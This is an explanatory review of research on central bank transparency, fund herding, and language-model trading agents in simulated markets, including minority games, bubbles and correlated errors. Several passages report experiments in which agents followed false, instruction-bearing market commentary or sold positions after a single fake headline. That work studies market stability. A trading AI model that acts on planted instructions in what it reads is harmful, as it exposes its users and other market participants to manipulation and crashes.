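*Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility* (Middeldorp, 2011) covers 24 economies with different income levels and measures transparency with an index compiled by Dincer and Eichengreen. Where central banks were more transparent, forecasts of interest rates three months ahead were more accurate and rates were less volatile. This contradicts the idea that greater openness usually makes markets less stable, at least for interest rates, which the central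 bank largely controls. A bank that explains its plans gives outsiders information about its future decisions that they would find hard to get any other way.

Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, model how disclosure could instead make markets worse at predicting policy. Traders in the model can pay for information about future policy, and they buy less of it when the central bank publishes more. The market's predictions can worsen even if the public information is more precise than the private information. In the model, the bank does best to withhold some of its information when that information is of intermediate precision. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2008) recreated the model as a laboratory market in *Central bank communication and crowding out of private information*, and participants did buy less information.

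These findings are compatible with the results for the 24 economies. Traders may do less research of their own and still predict interest rates better if the central bank's information is more useful than the information they stop collecting.

Frequent central bank communication has a worse record than transparency in general. Lustenberger and Rossi's *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?* (2020) found, in a large sample of countries, that transparency had only limited effects on the accuracy and dispersion of forecasts, and that these effects varied by country and by the quantity forecast. More communication increased both errors and disagreement. Their earlier column, *More Frequent Central Bank Communication Worsens Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2018), suggested that too many official voices might create a "cacophony".

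Overreliance on a shared signal makes forecasts more alike, so it would not produce this pattern. If several officials' speeches point in different directions, forecasters no longer share one public signal. Each has to decide which official to believe, and their errors begin to differ. The problem would then be conflicting signals, and publishing one clear forecast might solve it.

Another explanation is that central banks talk more when the economy is hard to predict. Forecast errors and disagreement would rise in such periods even if the speeches helped. Studies of transparency can have the opposite problem and overstate its benefits, since a country may make its central bank more open while bringing inflation under control, which itself makes forecasting easier. Central banks choose when to disclose, so comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effects of disclosure from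 the reasons for it.

The best amount of central bank openness also depends on the outcome being measured. VoxEU's *Are OECD central banks too transparent?* estimates an optimum of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 15, or 7.5 for the richer OECD countries. This optimum concerns how long changes in inflation persist, so it does not conflict with evidence that interest rates are less volatile under more open central banks.

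### Large moves on announcement days

Prices often jump when an important figure comes out, but simple arithmetic shows why publishing the figure may not make the market more volatile.

Suppose a share's value will become known in 25 trading days, and its variance given what investors know now is 100. If the price is always the best available forecast, successive price changes are uncorrelated, because any predictable change would already be in the price. The variances of the daily changes therefore add up to 100 over the 25 days, and disclosure affects only how that total is divided among the days.

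If the news arrives evenly, each day has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If one announcement instead resolves half the uncertainty, its day has a variance of 50, and the other 24 days share the remaining 50.

| | Standard deviation on announcement day | Standard deviation on each other day | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News arrives evenly | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Half the news comes in one announcement | 7.1 | 1.4 | 100 |

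Volatility has more than tripled on the announcement day and fallen by more than a quarter on each of the other days, so it is unchanged over the whole period. A researcher who looked only at the announcement day would see only the increase.

An announcement can still add excess volatility if traders overreact. If the price moves 20 per cent too much and corrects itself the next day, the announcement day has a variance of 72, the correction adds 2, and the total rises to 124. Disclosure can also reduce the total if it ends false rumours that would have moved the price up and down. To judge an announcement, researchers therefore need to measure volatility over the whole period and check whether the jump later reverses.

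### Measuring whether funds trade alike

Researchers also use later price reversals to judge the effects of herding by investment funds. They first need a measure of how much the funds trade in the same direction. The most common one comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For one share in one quarter it is

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF

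where B is the number of fund managers who increased their holding and S the number who reduced it. The term p is the share of buyers among all managers' trades in all shares that quarter. AF, the adjustment factor, is the average gap that chance alone would produce if every manager bought with probability p, independently of the others.

Suppose ten managers trade a share, seven of them buy, and p is 0.5. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Ten people flipping coins would produce an average gap of 0.123 by chance, so H is 0.2 − 0.123, or about 0.08. If 70 out of 100 managers buy, the average gap from chance is only 0.04, so H is 0.16. An even split gives a negative H, but H averages zero across many shares when managers trade independently.

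Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 341 managers of American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The average H was 0.027. If p is 0.5, this means that 52.7 per cent of the managers trading an average share were on one side of the market and 47.3 per cent were on the other. The median was 0.001, so there was almost no herding in a typical share. The average was 0.061 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.016 for the largest fifth, which accounted for 84 per cent of the managers' trading by value. They concluded that pension funds herded very little.

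The figure of 0.027 may understate managers' tendency to trade alike. Suppose each manager has a 60 per cent chance of buying in half of all shares and a 40 per cent chance in the other half. With ten active managers per share, the average H would be only about 0.024, because chance would produce most of the gap. But the correlation between any two managers would be 0.04, and with 100 managers that would make the variance of their net action about five times what independent coin flips would produce. H would then be about 0.06, although the managers' tendency to trade alike was the same. Differences in H between markets may therefore partly reflect the number of active traders. This can't easily explain why H is higher for small companies, since fewer managers usually trade their shares.

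The measure also cannot detect herding into or out of the whole stock market, as Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge. If good economic news led every manager to buy every share, p would be 1 and H would be zero. Yet a shared signal about interest rates or growth would probably have its largest effect on the market as a whole.

Institutions trade alike much more in corporate bonds than in shares. Cai, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Institutional Herding and Its Price Impact*, found an average H of about 0.10 for mutual funds and pension funds and 0.13 for insurance companies, compared with about 0.03 in studies of shares. H was 0.09 for bonds of good credit quality and 0.12 for risky ones. Herding was also strongest among small companies, so it seems strongest where reliable information is scarce. This fits the theory that people watch one another when they have little other information,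 and gives some reason to expect that better disclosure would reduce imitation. But riskier bonds and smaller companies differ in other ways too, such as how hard they are to sell.

### Whether prices later reverse

A price change should last if the herd is acting on accurate news, but should eventually reverse if the herd has pushed the price away from its fundamental value.

Wermers (1999), in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, studied almost all American mutual funds that held shares from 1975 to 1994. Shares that many funds bought together outperformed those they sold together by 4 per cent over the next six months, and the difference did not reverse. Wermers concluded that the funds had helped prices adjust to new information. The effect was weaker after 1984 and significant only for small companies. Cai and colleagues cite several later studies that did find reversals.

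When funds bought corporate bonds together, prices stayed higher afterwards, but when they sold together, prices fell and then gradually recovered. Cai and colleagues calculated that buying the bonds funds had sold most heavily, and betting against those they had bought most heavily, returned 2.5 per cent over six quarters, all of it from the recovery of the sold bonds. The return was 6 per cent for risky bonds and 8 per cent during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In the 2019 version of their paper, they again conclude that herd selling temporarily distorts prices, while herd buying helps prices reflect information.

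These reversals are evidence of excess volatility, but they do not show that the funds imitated one another. Suppose a rating agency downgrades a bond and seven of its ten active holders sell. The herding measure H is the same whether all seven acted on the announcement or six copied the first, because the formula counts only buyers and sellers, and quarterly holdings do not show who sold first.

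Cai and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing successive quarters. A fund's trades resembled other funds' trades from the previous quarter much more than they resembled its own earlier trades. The researchers interpret this as imitation, but some funds may simply respond to a downgrade more slowly than others, which would produce the same pattern.

A price reversal also does not prove that investors copied one another. Regulations tie insurance companies' investments to credit ratings, so a downgrade may force many of them to sell at once. The price then falls until other buyers appear and later recovers, even though no insurer copied another. Cai and colleagues found some evidence that mutual funds and pension funds bought bonds in these situations. They had seen the same downgrade as the insurers, but different rules allowed them to buy.

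## What language-model agents do when they share information

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and carries out the choice the model returns. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so they may respond to shared information in nearly the same way without seeing one another, as the GPT drivers did in the road game. Researchers who use these agents in place of people decide exactly what each one sees, so they can separate imitation from a common response more easily than with trading records.

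### Strong and weak models in the minority game

A company with a better model than its competitors may have an advantage, but it may lose that advantage once they use the same model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with 11 agents in the minority game. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, along with its own recent choices and results. It then wrote up to three sentences of reasoning that no other agent saw, and chose a side. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50.

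Suppose that after a given history, the weaker agents lean towards one side and choose it with probability ½ + ε. The stronger agents choose the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the population, the average choice, counted as positive in the direction of the lean, is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

As long as this is positive, the stronger agents' preferred side is the smaller one and they tend to win. It reaches zero at

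f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above f*, stronger agents who all follow the same rule put themselves in the majority. They could keep a small advantage by splitting between the two sides, but they would have to do this without communicating. The formula also implies that a more reliable model (one with a higher q) loses its advantage sooner as it spreads.

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, using games with either no stronger agents or one. These estimates put f* at 0.14, or about one and a half agents out of 11. The table shows the results. Each winner gained a point and each loser lost one. Because fewer than half of the agents can win, 11 agents choosing by coin flip would average −0.25 points.

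| Stronger agents | Games | Average payoff, stronger | Average payoff, weaker | Correlation between stronger agents | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | −0.26 | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 | | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 11 | 2 | −0.40 | | 0.16 | 2.59 |

When a group had one stronger agent, that agent did slightly better than the others. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the five weaker agents in their group. Groups made up only of weaker agents were as volatile as groups choosing by coin flip, while groups made up only of stronger agents were more than twice as volatile. A correlation of 0.16 between the stronger agents' choices is enough to explain this, because in a group of 11 it multiplies the variance by 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6.

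With eight possible histories and 11 agents, α is 0.73. At that value, the classical game's agents, which choose from simple tables, usually keep the total steadier than random choices would. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had the same public history and private records of their own results, but they did not learn to offset one another.

Each row of the table rests on only two or three games with one pair of models. The single stronger agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be chance. The loss with six stronger agents is clearer, but it does not prove that Gemini 3.1 Pro had detected the weaker agents' lean, because six agents out of 11 form a majority whichever side they favour. Chong and colleagues calculate that six agents with a shared rule would do worse than the others by 0.28 if the rule were unrelated to the lean and by 0.30 if it opposed the lean. The measured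 difference was 0.33.

The researchers also tested whether private randomness would reduce herding. Each agent's prompt included a random number between 0 and 1 that only that agent saw and that it could use or ignore. With six stronger agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.09 and σ²/N fell from 1.60 to 1.06, though these figures come from a single game. With two stronger agents the correlation almost disappeared, and with three it hardly changed. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and when there was only one stronger agent, it lost its advantage. Chong and colleagues did not run this test with 11 stronger agents, the number at which volatility had been highest.

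Few choices followed the number. The obvious way to use it as a coin flip is to choose side A when it is below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched that rule 58 per cent of the time and the weaker agents' choices 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet the weaker agents mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations. Their volatility when they played alone also fell to 0.67, lower than independent coin flips would produce, so the extra line must have changed their behaviour in some other way.

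For a large population with the same ε and q, in which six elevenths of the agents are stronger, Chong and colleagues' formula implies that agents who randomised properly would need to replace about 86 per cent of their choices with coin flips to come out ahead. With so many choices left to chance, the better model would contribute very little.

### Scarce and ample capacity

The minority game always sets the limit at half the population, but Johnson (2026) varied it in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource, such as a group of charging points, that could serve only C of them at once. The agents ran on models with 124 to 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but Johnson chose them because cars and medical devices could run them without a reliable internet connection.

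Each model predicted the next level of demand from recent levels, and outside software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a setting that ranged from 0, for doing the opposite of the prediction, to 1, for following it. Johnson compared five types of population. The more sophisticated ones mixed different models, and their agents adjusted their settings with experience. In the most sophisticated one, agents with similar settings also formed groups.

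Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but with more room the most sophisticated populations did best and almost never overloaded it.

However, the agents in the simplest population flip independent coins rather than using a language model. Each of the seven agents uses the resource with probability C/7, where C is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity. The designer has therefore built the capacity into their behaviour, while agents in the other populations never learn it. The table gives the calculated chance that seven independent agents overload the resource with these weighted coins and with fair ones.

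| Capacity | Coins weighted to capacity | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than weighted ones when capacity is below half the population and better when it is above half. Johnson found the same crossover, but neither kind of coin is sophisticated. With room for one agent, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, about as often as fair coins would. This is probably because the agents' settings start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. If their predictions are similar, the agents who follow them offset those who do the opposite, so about half the population tries to use the resource whatever its capacity. When there is room for five or six, this prevents overload but leaves places empty.

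Johnson's comparison of populations with and without groups is more informative because the populations were otherwise identical. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was six, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was ten. Groups limit how many agents can act together. If all seven agents in the smaller population act together, Johnson's measure of the variance of demand is 7² = 49, while two groups of three and a single agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. With ample capacity, this limit is less necessary, and agents without groups spread their demand more evenly.

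Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models and told them the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and room for two, models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. The smaller models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had chosen at random with a probability of one half, to match the capacity, they would have overloaded it in 31 per cent. The runs also differed in how the researchers randomised choices and in the personalities they gave the agents, so model size may not explain the gap.

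These overloads could have occurred without the agents moving together. Four independent agents who each used the resource 74 per cent of the time would overload it about as often as the larger models did. In games with three agents and room for one, agents instructed to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds, while cautious ones did so in 25 per cent. Yet Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity implies that the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated in both cases. The optimists overloaded the resource because they asked for it too often. Private randomness can reduce herding, but it does not correct average demand that is too high.

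### Whether more capable models act more alike

Chong and colleagues' stronger agents were all copies of one model. In a real market, traders might use models from many companies, and their errors might then cancel out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines how much using different models can cancel out errors.

They divide each agent's order into two parts. One is proportional to the gap between the fundamental and the price, and pushes the price towards the fundamental. The other, r, is everything else, such as a reaction to a trend or a news story. If r has variance σ_r² for each agent and the average correlation between two agents' values is ρ, the same sum of variances and covariances as for the net action, divided by N², gives the variance of the average:

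Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ_r²/N + ρσ_r²

The second term, ρσ_r², is a floor that no number of additional agents can lower.

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each model five times and averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained and calculated how closely the remaining parts agreed for each of the 21 pairs of models. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of the variance.

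The correlation was higher for pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Together, these two factors explained 48 or 58 per cent of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. If this is right, buying models from different suppliers does little to reduce the correlation when all the models are very capable.

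The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would, because each model appears in six of them. One unusual model could therefore affect six results, and ordinary significance tests do not allow for this. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, and the scenarios also contained trends and analysts' opinions. Two models that both interpreted an analyst's opinion sensibly would count as correlated, and a weak model's erratic answers would lower its correlation with all the others.

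Larger studies outside trading have similar results. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and others, who found about 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers among more than 350 language models, and Goel and others, who found that models' errors become more similar as capability increases. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68. Capable models therefore probably share many errors, but it is much less certain how strongly their trades are correlated.

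### True and false information in simulated markets

Agents that act alike can still improve a market if they act on accurate information. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, which ran for 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were language-model agents that all ran on the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) and received a noisy estimate of the fundamental value each round.

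The price stayed closer to the fundamental value as these agents replaced more of the random traders. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini had the lowest general ability score of the three, but it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 units for each unit of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

This advantage depends on how easily orders move the price. In the model, the price changes by δ times the average order, so if every agent trades λ units for each unit of mispricing, one round multiplies the mispricing by 1 − δλ. In a thinner market, where δ is larger, the same orders would make the price overshoot if δλ exceeded 1, and the mispricing would grow if δλ exceeded 2.

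Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's information in every round. Generic commentary that pointed in different directions did little harm. In another version, agents read in all eight pieces that the estimate of the fundamental was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. With this commentary, the pricing error in markets made up entirely of language models was five to seven times the error in markets of random traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent under the generic commentary.

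The researchers ran each condition only three times, and the false commentary was extreme. It was unanimous, appeared in every round and included instructions, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the harm came from sharing, because the generic commentary was shared too and the researchers didn't run a version in which some agents read that the estimate was too high and others that it was too low. The variance formula suggests that such opposing errors would largely have cancelled out.

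Under the generic commentary, volatility also increased with the share of language models, even though prices were more accurate. Part of that increase was probably warranted, because an accurate price has to jump when the fundamental does. Pricing error is therefore a better measure of harm in this market than volatility.

Wang and Saxena gave three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position in a share, and all three sold everything after seeing a single fake headline. The models did the same after reading a real hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

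The researchers then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the decisions observed earlier. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run, because all the agents sold their whole positions at nearly the same time. Even without false news, 400 agents who sold when the price fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. The number 400 is specific to this simulated market, because the effect depends on the size of each position compared with the number of willing buyers. Agents with the same opinions would cause less damage if they sold gradually or at different times.

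### Bubbles without false news

Prices can also move away from the fundamental price when nobody has spread false information. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Hommes's laboratory markets with 15 language models. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, and the price was their average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05. A rise of 1 in the average forecast therefore raised the price by about 0.95, which is a very strong positive feedback. The agents knew that the asset paid an average dividend of 3 and that the interest rate was 5 per cent, so they could work out the fundamental price as 3/0.05 = 60.

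When all six agents used the same model, the results fell into three groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. Seven other models avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts. The remaining five produced bubbles, four of them in every run, and some prices rose to about 15 times the fundamental value. Five of the six original markets with people also produced bubbles.

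Bubbles came from models of intermediate capability, which could project an accelerating trend and would forecast very high prices. The weakest models did not extrapolate trends strongly enough to start a bubble, while some of the strongest calculated the fundamental price. Qwen3-14B, one of the intermediate models, stopped producing bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

Saxena and colleagues found that mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. They put six models, two of which had produced bubbles on their own, in one market. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. The models that had always forecast 60 on their own did not hold the price there, because that forecast earned little when others were following a trend.

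To study this adaptation, the researchers placed one agent running a different model with five running Qwen3-14B. When the added agent was Gemini 3 Flash, it tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and earned 320 points, but the bubbles took longer to form. So the agent that earned more from its forecasts also made the market less stable. This fits Hommes's account of people who switch to whichever rule has recently forecast best.

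These results do not show that diversity is generally harmful, because Saxena and colleagues tested only one market with six different models. Some models may also have already known the published experiment. Gemini 3 Flash recognised it and sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in the instructions. Its steadiness in a market of its own copies may not carry over to real shares, because traders cannot calculate a real share's fundamental value by dividing two known numbers.

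Other simulated markets also give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that older models mostly kept prices near fundamental value, and formed weaker bubbles and used less varied strategies than people. A survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describes two more. In Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways that could affect stability. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread until they produced bubbles.

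### Ignoring other traders but trusting the same text

Ren and colleagues report that, in experiments at the Federal Reserve, language models herded less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. If language models were more inclined than people to copy other traders, all these risks would be greater.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same work, which repeated an experiment first run with financial professionals. The models followed their private signals in 61 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for people. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of people's. When the researchers gave the models explicit guidance on maximising profit, they began to join profitable cascades, although they still passed up most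 of them. They also joined more unprofitable ones.

These results are compatible with the correlated mistakes in Ross and colleagues' market, because the agents had different information. In the herding experiment, each agent had a private signal, so agents who trusted their signals made independent mistakes. In the market, every agent read the same false commentary, so those who trusted it made the same mistake. Ren and colleagues also describe a study, Fin-Bias, in which models largely copied the analyst's rating in a report, even when it was fake. Language models may therefore be less prone than people to imitate one another, but still very prone to respond in the same way to shared information.

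Whether similar reasoning helps also depends on the task. When agents agree on an accurate estimate, they bring the price closer to the fundamental value, but in the minority game agreeing makes them lose. In the forecasting market, agents benefit from agreeing, whether on the fundamental value or on a trend.

In real markets, much depends on how many agents have their own information. Agents who read the same news and use the same data services would resemble those in the market with shared commentary more than those in the herding experiment, even if none looked at another agent's trades.

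### Agents in live markets

Language-model agents already trade with real money, mainly for private investors. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American broker, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading through agents by September 2026. This figure does not show how much the accounts trade or how many use the same model. In Alpha Arena, a public contest that Ren and colleagues describe, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Each started with $10,000, according to Saxena and colleagues, and most lost money over a short season. The contest was too small to show how such agents affect prices.

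People in the industry disagree about how fast trading through agents will spread. Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data company Nansen, predicted that it will be normal by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Professional traders said in November 2026 that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for some time (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

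Ren and colleagues note that nobody has yet applied standard measures of herding, such as the one Lakonishok and colleagues used for pension funds, to agents in live markets. There is some evidence of crowding, however. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's share returns, but the predictions became less useful as more people used such models. Speculators in the minority game remove predictable patterns in the same way, and the game's volatility can be high or low afterwards.

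Language models can also affect markets when people ask them for advice and then place their own orders. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds used generative AI much more after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that the funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. If many investors consult the same chatbot about the same news, its answers may act as a public signal even though each person receives them privately.

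ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment, because investors lose access at times that have little to do with the shares they trade. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares five-minute periods during outages with other periods. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during outages and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent, and the result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. Vince Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University that also found a significant fall in trading during outages.

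During the outages, individual trades also moved prices less and the variance of returns fell. Over longer periods, trading with the help of generative AI made share prices more informative. The variance may have fallen because ChatGPT users normally push prices around together for no good reason. It may also have fallen because they normally bring news into prices sooner, so that without them prices move less but are also less accurate. The gain in long-run informativeness favours the second explanation, although both effects could occur at once. A fall in volume cannot distinguish between the explanations, because it does not show whether the missing investors would have bought and sold the same shares.

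## Ways to reduce the swings

Publishers can reduce the swings by changing the shared signal. Agents and the platforms that run them can change how the agents respond to it, and exchanges or regulators can limit the trading that follows.

### Changing the signal

A much more accurate signal can reduce the swings. In the beauty-contest game, however, a small improvement to a poor signal can make the average action more variable, because agents then rely on the signal more. A publisher who cannot make a large improvement could instead show the signal to fewer people.

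Cornand and Heinemann proposed this in 2008, and Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks’ disclosures*, call it partial publicity. Suppose that a share P of agents see the public signal y and the rest have only their private signals. The uninformed agents simply choose their private signal, and their errors cancel out in the average. If each informed agent puts a weight w on y, the average action is

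ā = Pw · y + (1 − Pw)θ

An informed agent's best response is then

a_i = rPw · y + (1 − rPw)E_i[θ]

Solving for w as before gives

w = τ_y / (τ_y + (1 − rP)τ_x)

This is the earlier formula with rP in place of r. Limiting the audience therefore reduces overreaction in two ways. Fewer agents receive y, and those who receive it respond to it less, because y is a poorer guide to what the others will do.

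The table shows the effect for r = 0.75 and precisions of 1.

| Share who see the signal | Weight on y, informed agents | Average weight on y, all agents | Variance of average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 89% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 0% | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hiding the signal from half the agents removes most of the volatility but makes individual decisions worse on average, because the excluded half lose useful information. The mean squared error is lowest when 89 per cent of agents see the signal, but it is only slightly lower than with full disclosure.

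Baeriswyl and Cornand's formula for the best audience implies that restricting the audience to some extent reduces the mean squared error whenever τ_y is below (3r − 1)τ_x. With r = 0.75, this includes public signals up to 1.25 times as precise as a private one. Svensson's objection that central banks know more than private agents is therefore weaker against partial publicity than against withholding information altogether. The objection still applies if the central bank's signal is more than twice as precise as a private one, since 3r − 1 is never above 2.

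A publisher can also tell everyone, but in vague terms. Each listener then interprets the statement a little differently and can't be sure how others have understood it. Baeriswyl and Cornand call this partial transparency and model it by adding a separate random error to each agent's view of y. In theory it is exactly equivalent to partial publicity. In the example above, individual errors with a variance of 0.25 have the same effect on volatility and accuracy as excluding 11 per cent of agents. These errors do less harm than an error of the same size in the signal itself, because they average out across agents.

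The two researchers tested both methods on 126 people, mainly students in Strasbourg, in groups of seven with a strong incentive to match one another (r = 0.85). Everyone played 15 rounds in which all seven saw the same public hint, 15 in which only five saw it, and 15 in which all seven saw it with individual errors. The table gives the average weight on the public hint, with the theoretical weight in brackets.

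| Accuracy of public hint | All see it | Five of seven see it | All see it with individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as private hint | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.48 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Lower than private hint | 0.74 (0.82) | 0.50 (0.43) | 0.47 (0.43) |

Both methods reduced the average weight by about the same amount. But when the hints were equally accurate, the five informed participants gave the public hint a weight of 0.67, almost the same as when everyone saw it. The average fell because the rules made the other two participants choose their private hints. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that informed people rely less on the public hint when they know others haven't seen it. Individual errors did change how people chose, although many participants may have settled on the midpoint between their two hints.

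Payoffs fell too. With equally accurate hints, participants earned an average of 306 points per round when everyone saw the public hint, 171 when five saw it and 180 when it contained individual errors. Theory predicted a fall because participants in this experiment gained as a group from agreement, unlike the agents in Morris and Shin's game. Reducing reliance on a public signal has a drawback wherever agreement is valuable in itself.

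Partial publicity is also unfair to the people it excludes. In the experiment, informed participants earned 270 points per round and uninformed ones lost 75. Baeriswyl and Cornand think a central bank could find it politically impossible to withhold important information from part of the market, and doubt that it could keep the information from spreading. In *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, Hüning and Meub (2016) show that leaks make the first recipients rely more heavily on the signal, because they expect others to learn it later from the media or from other people's actions. The best initial audience is therefore smaller than in the original model.

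Baeriswyl and Cornand therefore prefer vague statements over statements made only to selected audiences. Vagueness has a long history in central banking. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, joked in 1987 that he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence". But interest rates have been less volatile where central banks were more open, so vagueness seems a poor general policy. It may also be less fair than it appears, since large firms can pay specialists to interpret an unclear statement.

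### Spreading out the response

Agents can also respond to the same signal more slowly or at different times. Slower learning reduces the swings in a crowded minority game. Slower correction of forecast errors steadies a market with negative feedback, but with positive feedback, slower correction only makes the errors last longer.

Automatic selling rules need a different remedy, because the danger comes from many agents reaching the same threshold together. Suppose 100 agents each hold one block of the same share and sell it once the price falls a set percentage below its starting level. Other investors buy up to 20 blocks a day at the current price. Every further block sold that day lowers the price by 0.05 percentage points. In one version, all 100 agents sell after a fall of 5 per cent. In the other, their thresholds are evenly spread from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

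| Fall caused by news | Result with one shared threshold | Result with spread thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a day for ten days | 100 blocks sold on day 5, extra fall of 4 points | 10 blocks sold each day, no extra fall |
| 4 points in one day | No sales, total fall of 4% | About 60 blocks sold, total fall of about 6% |
| 5 points in one day | 100 blocks sold, total fall of 9% | About 80 blocks sold, total fall of about 8% |
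| 10 points in one day | 100 blocks sold, total fall of 14% | 100 blocks sold, total fall of 14% |

Spreading the thresholds works very well in a gradual decline, because buyers have time to absorb the sales. It helps little in a sudden fall that crosses many thresholds at once, and it makes a moderate fall worse by prompting sales by agents who would otherwise have waited. Some clients also sell earlier, and others later, than they would under the rule their adviser thinks best.

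Staggered execution works in the sudden falls too. If all 100 agents keep the 5 per cent threshold but sell a fifth of their block on each of five days, they sell 20 blocks a day in total and cause no extra fall. However, each agent has a reason to sell everything at once. In the gradual decline, agents who sell over five days lose an average of 7 per cent, while a single agent who sells everything on the first day loses only about 5 per cent. A platform or regulator may therefore have to impose staggered execution. Other traders could also learn the pattern and sell ahead of the later instalments.

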